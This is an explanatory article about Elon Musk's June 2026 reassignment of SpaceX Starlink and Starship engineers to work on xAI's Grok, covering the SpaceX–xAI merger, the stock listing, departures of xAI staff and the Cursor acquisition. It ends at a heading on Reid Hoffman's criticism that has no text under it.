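# Elon Musk's reassignment of SpaceX and Starlink engineers to Grok, June 2026

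## What are Grok, xAI and SpaceX, and how did they become one company?

On 28 June 2026 Elon Musk wrote on his social network, X, that SpaceX was improving its AI models and tools much faster because dozens of its leading Starlink and Starship engineers were spending much of their time on them. Reporters took this as an attempt to repair Grok, the company's chatbot. Eastmoney's *太空人做“硅基人”* (2026), a Chinese news report published two days later, said that Grok was losing users and that SpaceX had sent in the engineers to remake it.

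SpaceX, the rocket company Musk founded in 2002, launches satellites and astronauts, runs the satellite internet service Starlink and is developing a very large rocket, Starship. Since February 2026 it has also owned xAI, the artificial intelligence company Musk started in 2023, and through it Grok and X.

### How a language model is made

Grok is a family of large language models and the chatbot that runs on them. The name comes from a verb that the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein coined for deep, intuitive understanding. xAI first released the chatbot to a small group of users in November 2023. People can now use it in X, in its own apps, on its website and in Tesla cars. Businesses can also connect their own software to the models.

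A language model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes in text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The model's abilities depend on the values of its parameters, which engineers find by training the model in stages.

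Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The software feeds the model a passage from a huge collection of text and checks how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.7 if the model gave the right token a one-in-two chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. An algorithm then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. The result is a foundation model, which continues text fluently and has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet very good at following instructions.

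Post-training turns the model into a usable assistant. People write good answers, grade the model's attempts and correct its mistakes, and engineers train the model further on that material. xAI has a human data team for this work, with hundreds of experts in subjects from finance to science, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

Post-training also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Programming suits this method because a computer can score the model's code by running tests on it. People don't have to write out the right answers, but they do have to build the tasks, the tests and the system that runs thousands of attempts at once.

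xAI trained Grok 4.5, the model it was testing when Musk made his announcement, in stages. According to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*, xAI began with V9, a foundation model of 1.5 trillion parameters that finished training in late May. V9 was about three times the size of the model then answering users on X. xAI next gave it "supplemental training" on data from Cursor, an AI coding company that SpaceX had agreed to buy. Reinforcement learning followed, and Musk wrote at the end of June that it was still improving the results. xAI later said the reinforcement learning used hundreds of thousands of tasks, most of them in software engineering.

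Every stage takes compute. SpaceX's prospectus for investors, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), defines compute broadly as the processors, networking, storage and power systems needed to train and run AI models. The processors are mostly GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once. The amount of arithmetic in pre-training grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a large model requires far more than one machine. xAI used tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs for Grok 4.5, and these have to exchange results continually during training. Answering users' questions after training also takes compute.

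xAI's main site is Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, whose first stage took 122 days to build. A second complex, Colossus II, lies partly in Memphis and partly in Southaven, across the border in Mississippi. SpaceX describes it as part of a training cluster on the scale of a gigawatt, which is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

### From start-up to subsidiary

Musk and 11 researchers founded xAI in March 2023. He had co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and left its board in 2018. Condon and O'Brien attribute xAI's founding partly to his dislike of OpenAI (*‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, 2026).

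In March 2025 xAI bought X, formerly Twitter, with shares. The deal valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after subtracting X's $12 billion of debt. Grok gained an audience and a constant supply of new text, and the merged company took on the debt.

SpaceX bought that merged company on 2 February 2026, again for shares. *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reported the same day that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. The 2025 deal had valued xAI and X together at $113 billion, so their valuation had more than doubled in ten months. Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller, so the price was not negotiated between independent parties. SpaceX accounts for both mergers as transactions "between entities under common control" and has recast its earlier results to include xAI and X. Its 2025 AI figures therefore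 cover a year when xAI was still a separate company.

Musk's stated reason for the merger was to put data centres in space. He argued that AI needs more electricity than can comfortably be supplied on Earth, while satellites have constant sunlight and SpaceX can launch them. He estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two to three years. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Condon and O'Brien that he would be surprised to see data centres move from land to orbit. Mogensen, in *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX with xAI*, noted that the plan could involve as many as a million satellites and depended on Starship, which was behind schedule and had barely shown that it could put satellites into orbit. Musk's estimate also fits poorly with SpaceX's prospectus, in which the company expected to begin deploying computing satellites "as early as 2028". SpaceX might therefore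 be launching only the first of them when, by his forecast, orbit would already be the cheapest option.

A more mundane explanation is that xAI needed money. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. The two explanations are compatible, but the financial one doesn't depend on a new rocket.

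xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026 and to SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, after President Trump told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Most people know it as xAI.

### Starlink, Starship and the people who build them

Starlink sells satellite internet access, which customers connect to through a small dish. Its satellites fly in low Earth orbit, much nearer the ground than traditional communications satellites, so signals make the round trip quickly. By the end of March 2026, the service had about 10.3 million subscribers in 164 countries and more than 9,600 satellites, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Starlink is also the part of SpaceX that makes a profit. In 2025 it brought in $11.4 billion of the group's $18.7 billion revenue and made an operating profit of $4.4 billion.

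Starlink's engineers design satellites, dishes and the factories that mass-produce them. They also write the software that runs thousands of satellites as one network, switching each customer's connection from one satellite to the next as the satellites cross the sky. The next generation of satellites is planned to have much more capacity, with each able to send one terabit per second to users on the ground.

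Starship is a two-stage rocket, and both stages are meant to be reused. The lower stage, Super Heavy, has 33 engines, and SpaceX recovers it by catching it with mechanical arms on the launch tower. In its June prospectus, SpaceX expected Starship to begin carrying payloads to orbit in the second half of 2026. Starship engineers work on engines, tanks, heat shielding, flight control software and launch equipment. They learn largely by flying test vehicles and studying what went wrong.

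SpaceX's prospectus describes the company's five-step engineering method, "The Algorithm": make the requirements "less dumb", delete parts and processes, optimise what remains, speed it up, and automate last. The usual work of SpaceX and Starlink engineers doesn't include training language models, but both groups write a lot of software and run large, expensive systems in which small faults spread.

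### The stock market listing of June 2026

SpaceX filed its prospectus on 20 May, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 12 June at an offer price of $135. That price valued the company at $1.77 trillion and made the listing the largest in history. The shares closed the first day at $161, up 19 per cent.

Reports differ on how much SpaceX raised because they count different shares. The company first sold 555.56 million shares at $135 each, raising $75 billion. The banks that managed the sale also held a "greenshoe" option, a common arrangement that lets them sell more shares than the original offer, in this case 15 per cent more. If the price holds up, they buy the extra shares from the company at the offer price. If it falls, they can buy shares in the market instead, which helps to support the price. SpaceX's price held up, so the banks exercised the option. Reuters' *SpaceX IPO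 haul rises to $85.7 billion after underwriters exercise greenshoe* (2026) gave the new total on 15 June, but Fortune (2026) was still using roughly $75 billion in August.

SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026) reports 638,888,888 shares and gross proceeds of about $85.7 billion, but that many shares at $135 each come to $86.25 billion. The difference of roughly $0.55 billion is close to the $500 million or so that the press expected the banks to charge in fees, so the "gross" figure is probably what was left after fees.

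SpaceX presented itself to these investors mainly as an AI company. It estimated that the markets it might compete in were worth $28.5 trillion in total (Lichtenberg, *SpaceX IPO targets $28.5 trillion total addressable market*, 2026). AI made up 93 per cent of that, mostly software for businesses, while rockets, Starlink and mobile services together came to about $2 trillion (Bloomberg, *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market*, 2026).

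A total addressable market is the revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer, not a forecast of sales, and SpaceX itself warned that its market estimates were "inherently uncertain and imprecise". AI's actual revenue in 2025, including X's, was far smaller, at $3.2 billion, or about 17 per cent of the company's total, and Morningstar put the division's loss for the year at $6.4 billion. Investors had bought shares a little over two weeks before Musk wrote about the engineers, and almost all the growth they were promised was to come from AI, the company's weakest division.

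### What the merger made possible

Before SpaceX and xAI merged in February 2026, a Starlink engineer assigned to Grok would have been working for a separate company with different investors. The two companies would have needed to agree on who paid him, what information he could see and who owned the results. After the merger they were one group with Musk as chief executive, so he could treat moving engineers to Grok as a staffing decision. In May he said that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and become SpaceX's AI division, although it legally remained a subsidiary.

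The group reports its business in three segments: Space, which includes Starship; Connectivity, which is mainly Starlink; and AI. The June announcement described engineers from Space and Connectivity working for the AI segment. Shareholders could not own the rocket business without also owning the chatbot business, and Musk kept majority voting control.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

- 2 February: SpaceX buys xAI.
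- March: Musk writes that xAI "was not built right first time around" and is being rebuilt. Fortune (2026) counts nine of his 11 co-founders gone.
- 10 April: Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink executive, becomes president of xAI.
- 20 May: SpaceX files its prospectus.
- 8 June: Jack Garabedian, a Starlink engineer, takes over Grok's human data team.
- 12 June: SpaceX shares begin trading. Four days later the company announces that it will buy Cursor for $60 billion.
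- 28 June: Musk says that dozens of Starlink and Starship engineers are working on AI.
- 8 July: xAI, now under the name SpaceXAI, releases Grok 4.5, its first model trained with Cursor, as Moon reported in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026).
- 12 August: Grok 4.6 comes out.
- 14 August: SpaceX completes the Cursor purchase, which Moon covered in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026).
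- 21 September: Grok 4.7 follows, with changes aimed at longer tasks and at safety, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.
- October: SpaceXAI becomes SpaceX Super Intelligence.
- 25 November: IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026) relays reports that Musk has criticised the company's AI progress while it rents computing capacity to rivals, Anthropic and Google among them.
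- 1 December: Cursor has lost its name and become Grok Build, according to Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*.

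## What did Musk announce in June 2026, and who moved?

Musk made the June announcement in a post on X on a Sunday. According to Eastmoney's Chinese paraphrase, he said SpaceX's models and tools were improving faster mainly because dozens of engineers were already spending much of their time on AI. On that wording, he was describing work that had already begun, and he neither gave an order nor reassigned anyone.

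Musk's phrase "models and tools" covers both the language models and the software around them. One such tool is Grok Build, xAI's coding harness, which lets a model open files, run code and fix what fails. Musk wrote the same day that Grok Build was becoming more effective, according to *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Some of the engineers may have been working on this kind of software, which is closer to a satellite programmer's usual work than training a language model is.

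In other statements about AI that weekend, Musk promised a newly trained model every month for the rest of the year and said that engineers from Cursor were helping to develop the new foundation model. Their help may also explain the faster progress. Eastmoney's account gives no figure for how much faster the work was going or how much of the gain came from the Starlink and Starship people.

### From a post to a reassignment

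Eastmoney's headline translates roughly as "SpaceX's Starlink and Starship engineers are comprehensively improving the Grok model", and its reporter wrote that SpaceX had dispatched them to remake it. A dispatched engineer has a new post and usually a new manager, and someone else takes over the old work. Musk's wording was that engineers were giving AI a lot of their time, which they could still do while keeping their old managers and satellite work. That fits a loan of time better than a transfer, though it doesn't rule out that some people had moved permanently.

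"Overhaul" is also a misleading word for what happened in June, because Musk had already been overhauling xAI for months. In March he compared rebuilding the company to an earlier process at Tesla, as Fortune reported, and a large reorganisation followed in April. The June announcement came near the end of that process, or at least well into it.

Eastmoney's account of Musk's post doesn't mention OpenAI or Anthropic, or say that the engineers were there to catch up with them. The impression that they were sent to rescue Grok comes from users leaving Grok, co-founders leaving xAI, and criticism from the investor Reid Hoffman, who had called xAI an utter disaster and SpaceX's AI strategy a way of buying attention. Hoffman was an early backer of OpenAI, so he is hardly neutral.

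The reporters' reading is still reasonable. On the day of the announcement, Musk wrote that early tests showed Grok 4.5's performance was "close to, perhaps exceeding" that of Anthropic's Claude Opus. In April Michael Nicolls, the Starlink executive who had just taken charge of xAI, told staff that the company was "clearly behind" and was trying to catch up as quickly as possible. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* listed the rivals as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In August Musk told Cursor's employees that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. The people running the division plainly wanted to catch up, and the engineers were presumably part of that effort, but that connection is the reporters' inference.

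### What Musk left out

Musk didn't name any of the engineers or give a number more exact than "dozens". He didn't say what share of their working week they spent on AI, when the arrangement had started or how long it would last. He also didn't say how many came from Starlink and how many from Starship, what they were working on or whom they reported to.

Without a start date, it is hard to credit the engineers with any specific work. Those who arrived in April could have worked on the computers that trained V9, the foundation model under Grok 4.5, but that training had ended by mid-June, so anyone who arrived then could only have helped with the later stages, the tools or the next model.

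The duration matters more to the rest of SpaceX. A Starlink programmer's colleagues can probably cover for him if he spends three weeks tracking down a fault in xAI's computers, but Starlink has to replace him if he spends two years there. The split between Starlink and Starship also matters, because Starlink was a working service and Starship was still in development, so the same number of absences could affect them quite differently.

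### How many people is "dozens"?

"Dozens" normally means at least two dozen, and a chief executive would probably say "a hundred" if the number were that high, so the estimated range is 24 to 99 engineers. SpaceX had 22,621 employees and xAI had roughly 1,200. The last column of the table assumes that each engineer spent half a normal working week on AI.

| Engineers | Share of SpaceX's workforce | Equivalent share of xAI's workforce | The same, at half time |
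|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.1% | 2% | 1% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 4% | 2% |
| 99 | 0.4% | 8% | 4% |

The numbers are tiny for SpaceX as a whole but noticeable for xAI, though even 99 full-time engineers would have increased xAI's staff by less than 10%.

Half time is only a guess, and Musk's words fit a wide range of cases. If 24 engineers each gave a third of their time, xAI gained the equivalent of eight full-time people. If 99 each gave three-quarters, it gained about 74.

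The comparison with xAI's whole workforce probably makes the help look smaller than it was, because that workforce includes recruiters, managers and other staff who aren't engineers. If engineers and researchers made up half of the 1,200, which is another assumption, 24 to 99 newcomers would equal 4 to 16 per cent of the technical staff, before any allowance for part-time work.

xAI had also been losing people. Business Insider reported in April that it had shed dozens of employees since February, including parts of the teams behind its image and video generator and its Macrohard project, which was developing AI agents to operate computers. The visitors from SpaceX may therefore have done little more than restore the earlier headcount, and with people of a different background.

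Headcount is a crude measure. Musk said these were leading engineers, so 0.4 per cent of SpaceX's staff could include a much larger share of the people its other engineers turn to when something breaks. Nobody outside the company can check that without the engineers' names.

### The people who had already moved

A handful of names are public, and they come from leaks that predate the June announcement.

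| Who | Earlier job | Role at xAI | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed SpaceX and Tesla engineers | Not stated | Helping with the reorganisation, around March | People with knowledge of the matter told Business Insider |
| Michael Nicolls | Senior vice president of Starlink | President, April | A person with knowledge of the change told Business Insider |
| Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering at SpaceX | Head of compute infrastructure, April | Business Insider's report on a leaked memo; earlier job from LinkedIn |
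| Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software | Head of data, April | Business Insider's report on the same memo |
| Jake Palmer | Not stated | Head of physical infrastructure, April | Business Insider's report on the same memo |
| Jack Garabedian | Starlink engineer, at SpaceX since 2021 | Head of the human data team, 8 June | An internal note that Bloomberg saw |

Around March, engineers from Tesla and SpaceX came into xAI's office in Palo Alto, California, to assist with the changes, according to Business Insider's sources. The visits are sometimes called an audit, which is a more specific description than the sources gave. They didn't say how many engineers came or report any findings, and it isn't clear how much the visitors were judging xAI's staff rather than helping them. At the time, the company's structure was changing constantly, and Musk sometimes had dozens of people reporting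 directly to him.

Nicolls's April memo is much more specific. He told staff that the training performance of xAI's computers was "embarrassingly low" and that the company planned to improve it significantly within two months. He also announced that, effective immediately, Dueri would run compute infrastructure, Monson would run data, and Palmer would run physical infrastructure. Business Insider gave no earlier employer for Palmer, so he may not have come from SpaceX.

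Nicolls put other people in charge of training the models. Devendra Chaplot, a former researcher at Facebook and the AI start-up Thinking Machines who had joined xAI a month earlier, led pre-training. Aditya Gupta led post-training and reinforcement learning, and Aman Madaan was responsible for the tools and data pipelines used for training. Beibin Li, previously at Microsoft and Meta, led post-training for Grok's coding model. Xuhui Jia, who had worked at Google DeepMind, shared responsibility for image and video training with Yukun Zhu. Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsburg, who had come from Cursor in March, before SpaceX agreed to buy it, led the product team.

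Business Insider identified none of those eight as a SpaceX engineer. So in April, the SpaceX people whose backgrounds are known were in charge of the company itself, its computing systems and its data, while others trained the models. This helps somewhat in guessing what the unnamed engineers were doing in June, but a list of managers gives little information about who worked for them.

Garabedian, who came from Starlink, replaced Diego Pasini as head of the human data team. Pasini was a college-aged engineer who had been at xAI for a year and a half. In the role, Garabedian would have some influence over what Grok learns to treat as a good answer. Bloomberg called him both an executive and an engineer, so his seniority at Starlink is somewhat unclear.

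It is also unclear how many of these people gave up their old jobs. Business Insider wrote that Nicolls had "taken on" the title of xAI president, and still described Dueri and Monson as directors at SpaceX. That suggests they were doing two jobs, much like the engineers in Musk's post. Bloomberg wrote that xAI had "brought over" Garabedian, which sounds more like an ordinary transfer.

Nicolls, Dueri, Monson and Garabedian are the four named people who clearly came from SpaceX. If Musk was counting all of them among his dozens, between 20 and 95 engineers remain anonymous. Nicolls, Monson and Garabedian worked on Starlink, but Dueri's programmes aren't clear from his title. None of the four was publicly identified as a Starship engineer, so Musk's announcement is the only evidence that Starship engineers moved.

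Later in 2026, Musk also replaced several leaders of the data-centre team with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses, according to The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*.

### The share price that week

SpaceX's shares fell sharply in the week before the announcement and rose on the Monday after it. Lawler and Peters (2026) reported in *X ai* that the shares first traded at $150 on 12 June, 11 per cent above the offer price, then jumped to $167 and dropped back to $155.

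At one point during the week of 22 June, SpaceX shares had lost everything they had gained since the listing. Eastmoney attributed the fall to doubts about SpaceX's AI business and fears of a technology bubble. The price fell to about $135 if the gains are counted from the offer price, or about $150 if they are counted from the first trade. SpaceX has roughly 13 billion shares, so the difference is almost $200 billion of market value.

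On Monday 29 June the shares began to rise again. Eastmoney suggested that the AI plans Musk had published over the weekend might have contributed. The options analyst Bob Lang saw the rebound as a sign that investors still wanted good AI companies, an explanation that does not depend on Musk's posts.

Even if Musk's posts did lift SpaceX's share price, investors had also just read that Grok 4.5 might match one of Anthropic's best models and that SpaceX would release a new model every month. Either would be bigger news than a change in how some engineers spent their time. A rise of just 1 per cent would have added between $18 billion and $20 billion to SpaceX's value, or nearly $200 million for each of the 99 engineers. Investors might have taken the engineers' move as a sign that Musk was serious about AI, but it is hard to believe that they valued the work itself so highly.

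Comparing SpaceX's shares with other AI companies' shares on the same day would help separate the effect of company news from market-wide moves, but it wouldn't separate the effects of Musk's individual posts.

Alternatively, the share price could have prompted the post. Investors had just marked SpaceX down partly because of its AI division, and Musk had good reason to show them that the division was improving. He also had a personal stake in the share price, which made him a trillionaire at $138, according to Lawler and Peters. But the only evidence for this explanation is the timing, which is also the main evidence that the post moved the shares.

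## Why did xAI need engineers from SpaceX?

By the time Musk wrote about the engineers in June 2026, all of xAI's other founders had left, along with more than 50 other people who worked on Grok's models. Musk had also admitted that Grok was behind its rivals at programming, which businesses pay for more readily than almost anything else a language model does. In the spring he tried to address both problems by reorganising xAI, offering jobs to people the company had once turned down, and agreeing to buy Cursor.

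### The founders

All 11 of xAI's co-founders left in a span of just under two years. Four had gone before SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February 2026, and the other seven left within eight weeks of the purchase. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reported the first six departures, and The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026) covered the last two. Some reports count 12 founders, including Musk.

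| Co-founder | Work or background | Left | Destination or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle Kosic | Infrastructure | Mid-2024 | Went to OpenAI |
| Christian Szegedy | Formerly at Google | February 2025 | Not stated |
| Igor Babuschkin | Chief engineer | August 2025 | Started a venture capital firm |
| Greg Yang | Formerly at Microsoft | January 2026 | Health |
| Tony Wu | Led the reasoning team | 9 February 2026 | Not stated |
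| Jimmy Ba | Led research and safety | 10 February 2026 | Tension over demands for better models |
| Toby Pohlen | Led Macrohard | By mid-March 2026 | Had run the project for only a few weeks |
| Zihang Dai | Senior technical staff | Week of 9 March 2026 | Not stated |
| Guodong Zhang | Led Imagine, the image and video generator | 12 March 2026 | Musk blamed him for the coding product and took away his main duties |
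| Manuel Kroiss | Led pre-training | March 2026 | Not stated |
| Ross Nordeen | Musk's "right-hand operator" | 27 March 2026 | Not stated |

xAI lost some very experienced researchers this way. Ba had co-written the 2014 paper on Adam, an algorithm that many developers use to adjust a model's parameters during training. Kroiss ran pre-training, which determines much of what a model can later learn to do.

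### Layoffs, firings and resignations

On 11 February, the day after Ba resigned, Musk divided xAI into four groups: Grok's chatbot and voice product, coding, Imagine and Macrohard. "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," he told staff, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He also laid off some employees that month.

Pohlen left within weeks of taking over Macrohard, and xAI then paused the project, according to *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). About a dozen senior engineers had also left.

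The first SpaceX engineers came to xAI around March, along with engineers from Tesla. Business Insider's sources said they were helping with the reorganisation. The Financial Times gave a harsher account, summarised by Reuters in *Musk ousts more xAI founders as AI coding effort falters, FT reports* (Babu, 2026). It described them as "fixers" who audited xAI and dismissed several employees whose work they judged inadequate.

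In May xAI laid off another ten people. The Information reported that by the middle of that month, more than 50 researchers and engineers on the Grok models had left since the merger through layoffs, firings or resignations. Briefs' *Musk's Newly Renamed SpaceXAI Has Lost Over 50 Researchers Since February* (2026) relayed that at least 11 went to Meta and seven to Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati.

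The reported departures from xAI included layoffs and firings, so the total doesn't measure how many people wanted to leave. Some accounts made the losses sound like pure poaching. Stocktwits' *SpaceX Faces Talent Drain As 50+ xAI Staff Reportedly Exit* first described all of them as leaving for other technology firms, then listed layoffs and firings a few lines later.

Fifty people are only about 4 per cent of xAI's 1,200 employees, but the pre-training team had shrunk to a handful, according to Briefs. xAI was then in the last weeks of training V9, the foundation model under Grok 4.5. A team that small can perhaps finish a training run once the main decisions have been made. Planning the next model is harder because someone has to choose its design, size and data, and by late June Musk was promising a new model every month.

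### Why people left

Overwork is the explanation with the most direct support. The Financial Times found that researchers were leaving because Musk's "extremely hardcore" demands had burned them out or because rivals had made them better offers. Staff also complained that the constant upheaval was hurting morale. Unhappy insiders are more likely to talk to reporters, but their accounts fit with where people went. According to The Next Web, Meta had reportedly offered some top researchers packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Few people leaving xAI can have had offers that large, but good researchers clearly didn't have to stay anywhere they disliked.

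Musk described the departures as part of a planned reorganisation. He told staff in February that some employees suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. That may be true of some of those who left, and he did push Zhang aside. But it poorly explains why Pohlen left weeks after getting one of the company's four main projects. Musk also apologised to rejected job applicants a month later, which chief executives don't usually do after a planned reorganisation.

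Money may have made it easier for xAI employees to leave. SpaceX paid for xAI with its own shares, so employees who held xAI stock came to own part of a larger company that Musk meant to list within months. People with valuable shares have less reason to put up with exhausting work, and some may have waited for the merger before leaving. The timing of the seven founders' exits fits this explanation, but it fits a reaction to the new management equally well. SpaceX's shares didn't trade publicly until 12 June, so the merger alone did not let anyone sell on the stock market. The four founders who left before February 2026 had other reasons.

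There is less evidence of a disagreement over what kind of research xAI should do. Ba reportedly resigned amid tension over demands to improve the models' performance, and Nolan described friction over technical demands and the pace of product development. Both sound like arguments about how much to deliver and how fast, and neither account mentions a dispute over research direction.

The Next Web blamed Musk's management style, which it thought worked well for building hardware but badly for research, where the best people have plenty of alternatives. It pointed out that Twitter lost about 80 per cent of its workforce within months of his buying it, but the comparison is weak because Musk cut most of those jobs deliberately. Nolan noted that researchers were changing employers throughout the AI industry in early 2026, although she considered the scale at xAI unusual. Long hours and outside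 offers together probably account for most of the resignations, because people are less willing to put up with long hours when they have a better offer.

### Finding replacements

Musk tried to solve xAI's problems by hiring. "Many talented people over the past few years were declined an offer," he wrote on 13 March, and he apologised to them. He and a colleague were reviewing old applications, and recruiters were contacting rejected candidates, often with better financial terms than before. xAI also hired two people from Cursor that week.

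xAI was looking for experienced AI researchers, who are scarce, and newspapers were reporting that its own researchers were burnt out. Working for Musk was part of the reason researchers were leaving xAI, but SpaceX's engineers were used to it and already on the payroll. This didn't make them experts in language models, but Musk could have them at work within days.

### Behind in coding

Musk said at a conference in March that "Grok is currently behind in coding," according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk is tearing xAI down to build it back up. Again*. He had to match Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which, like Grok Build, are coding agents that write, run and correct code over many steps. xAI employees told the Financial Times that Grok trailed both in coding benchmarks, though the published accounts gave no scores.

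On 12 March, the day Zhang announced his departure, Musk posted that xAI had not been built right and was being rebuilt "from the foundations up". Bloomberg Law's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026) linked the post to uncertainty over staff turnover. At the end of the month, The Next Web reported Musk as saying that the coding tools simply didn't work, a much stronger claim than the sentence it had quoted from the conference.

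The auditors from SpaceX and Tesla thought poor training data was one cause of the delay, according to the Italian business newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. That may explain some of the later appointments. In April a director of Starlink software took charge of xAI's data, and in June a Starlink engineer took over the team that writes and grades examples for Grok.

xAI's own colleagues were not convinced by Grok either. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported on 22 April that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt it for technical work because rival tools were more effective. Inside xAI, certain staff were writing code with Anthropic's Claude. The sources were anonymous and spoke only of some employees, but this is still more telling than a small gap on a benchmark. These people worked for the company that made Grok and had every reason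 to prefer it. Nicolls, xAI's new president, had told staff much the same thing that month, when he wrote that the company was behind.

It also means that the SpaceX engineers Musk sent to work on Grok came from a workforce that included some dissatisfied Grok users, who knew what was wrong with it.

### Why coding mattered so much

Companies will pay for a tool that saves their programmers time, while most people who chat with an AI model pay nothing. A coding agent also uses far more compute than a chatbot answering a typical question, because it runs the model again each time it reads a file or tries a fix. When customers pay by the token, a long programming job can bring in many times as much revenue as a conversation.

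Quiroz-Gutierrez valued the market for coding tools at $7.65 billion in 2025 and forecast $22.2 billion for 2030, which implies growth of about 24 per cent a year. xAI had little of this market. Before the Cursor acquisition, xAI had limited business adoption, according to Advisor Perspectives' *SpaceX Completes Its $60 Billion Cursor Acquisition* (2026).

xAI badly needed paying customers. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI division, which includes X, had an operating loss of $2.47 billion on revenue of $818 million, or about $3 for every dollar it took in. It also spent $7.7 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets. These figures come from SpaceX's updated prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

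A good coding agent can also help an AI company develop its next model faster, because AI companies write a lot of software, including the programs that train their models. xAI's staff could get some of that benefit by using Claude, but only by paying a competitor.

### Grok's users and test scores

By SpaceX's count, about 117 million people used Grok's AI features in March 2026, up 31 per cent from 89 million in December. Eastmoney wrote at the end of June that Grok was losing users. Both could be right if the decline began after March, or if Eastmoney meant the separate Grok app. SpaceX's figure covers Grok's features across its platforms, so it includes people who try one in X once a month, who are very different customers from programmers who work with an agent all day.

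Social Media Today calculated that only about 21 per cent of the 550 million people who used X or Grok each month used the AI features. The two services had about 6.3 million paying subscribers in total, of whom 4.4 million were on X's premium plans and fewer than two million were on other plans.

In the same prospectus, SpaceX called Grok one of the world's most advanced models. As its main evidence, SpaceX said that Grok had matched the leading models on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning with questions written and checked by experts, within two years of its first release, sooner than other developers had managed. Grok first came out in November 2023, so the claim covers its progress up to late 2025, not its ranking in spring 2026. A model can also do well on hard science questions but be poor at repairing large programs, so the claim doesn't contradict Musk's admission about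 coding.

### Buying Cursor

Cursor, legally Anysphere, launched its AI coding assistant in 2023, and by May 2026 more than a million people used it every day. It gave SpaceX three things xAI was short of: programmers as customers, engineers who had built a popular coding product, and data from their work, some of which later went into Grok 4.5. SpaceX had praised Cursor's "distribution to expert software engineers", which WTOP (2026) said was probably part of the attraction.

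SpaceX and Cursor announced a partnership in April. SpaceX would either pay Cursor $10 billion for their joint work or buy the company for $60 billion by the end of the year. On 16 June, four days after its shares began trading, SpaceX said it would buy Cursor.

SpaceX was paying a high price for Cursor. The $60 billion was almost eight times the estimated 2025 revenue of the entire coding tools market. Investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion in November 2025, and shortly before the partnership it was seeking funding at a valuation of more than $50 billion, according to *SpaceX to acquire vibe coding startup Cursor for $60B* (Deutscher, 2026).

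SpaceX paid for Cursor with about 389 million shares, according to MENA Startup Digest's *SpaceX Completes $60B Acquisition of AI Coding Startup Cursor*. That works out at roughly $154 a share and about 3 per cent of the company. SpaceX kept its cash for data centres and rockets, while its existing shareholders held a slightly smaller stake in a company that now included Cursor.

Cursor also had experience training models. It released Composer 2.5, its newest coding model, in May, after SpaceX had reportedly given it access to tens of thousands of GPUs. Deutscher reported that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks (artificially generated practice problems) as it had for the previous version. Cursor also used a training algorithm called Muon, and said its version of Muon could do some jobs on eight GPUs instead of the usual 16. xAI had plenty of GPUs but, after the spring, very few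 people left who specialised in this kind of work.

Cursor wanted the hardware. When SpaceX's purchase of the company closed on 14 August, Cursor wrote that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world", as quoted in The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

That was almost seven weeks after Musk's post about the engineers. In June, Cursor's staff could help as partners, and Musk said some were doing so. But they still worked for another company with its own product to run, while Musk could direct SpaceX's engineers himself.

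### Reid Hoffman's criticism

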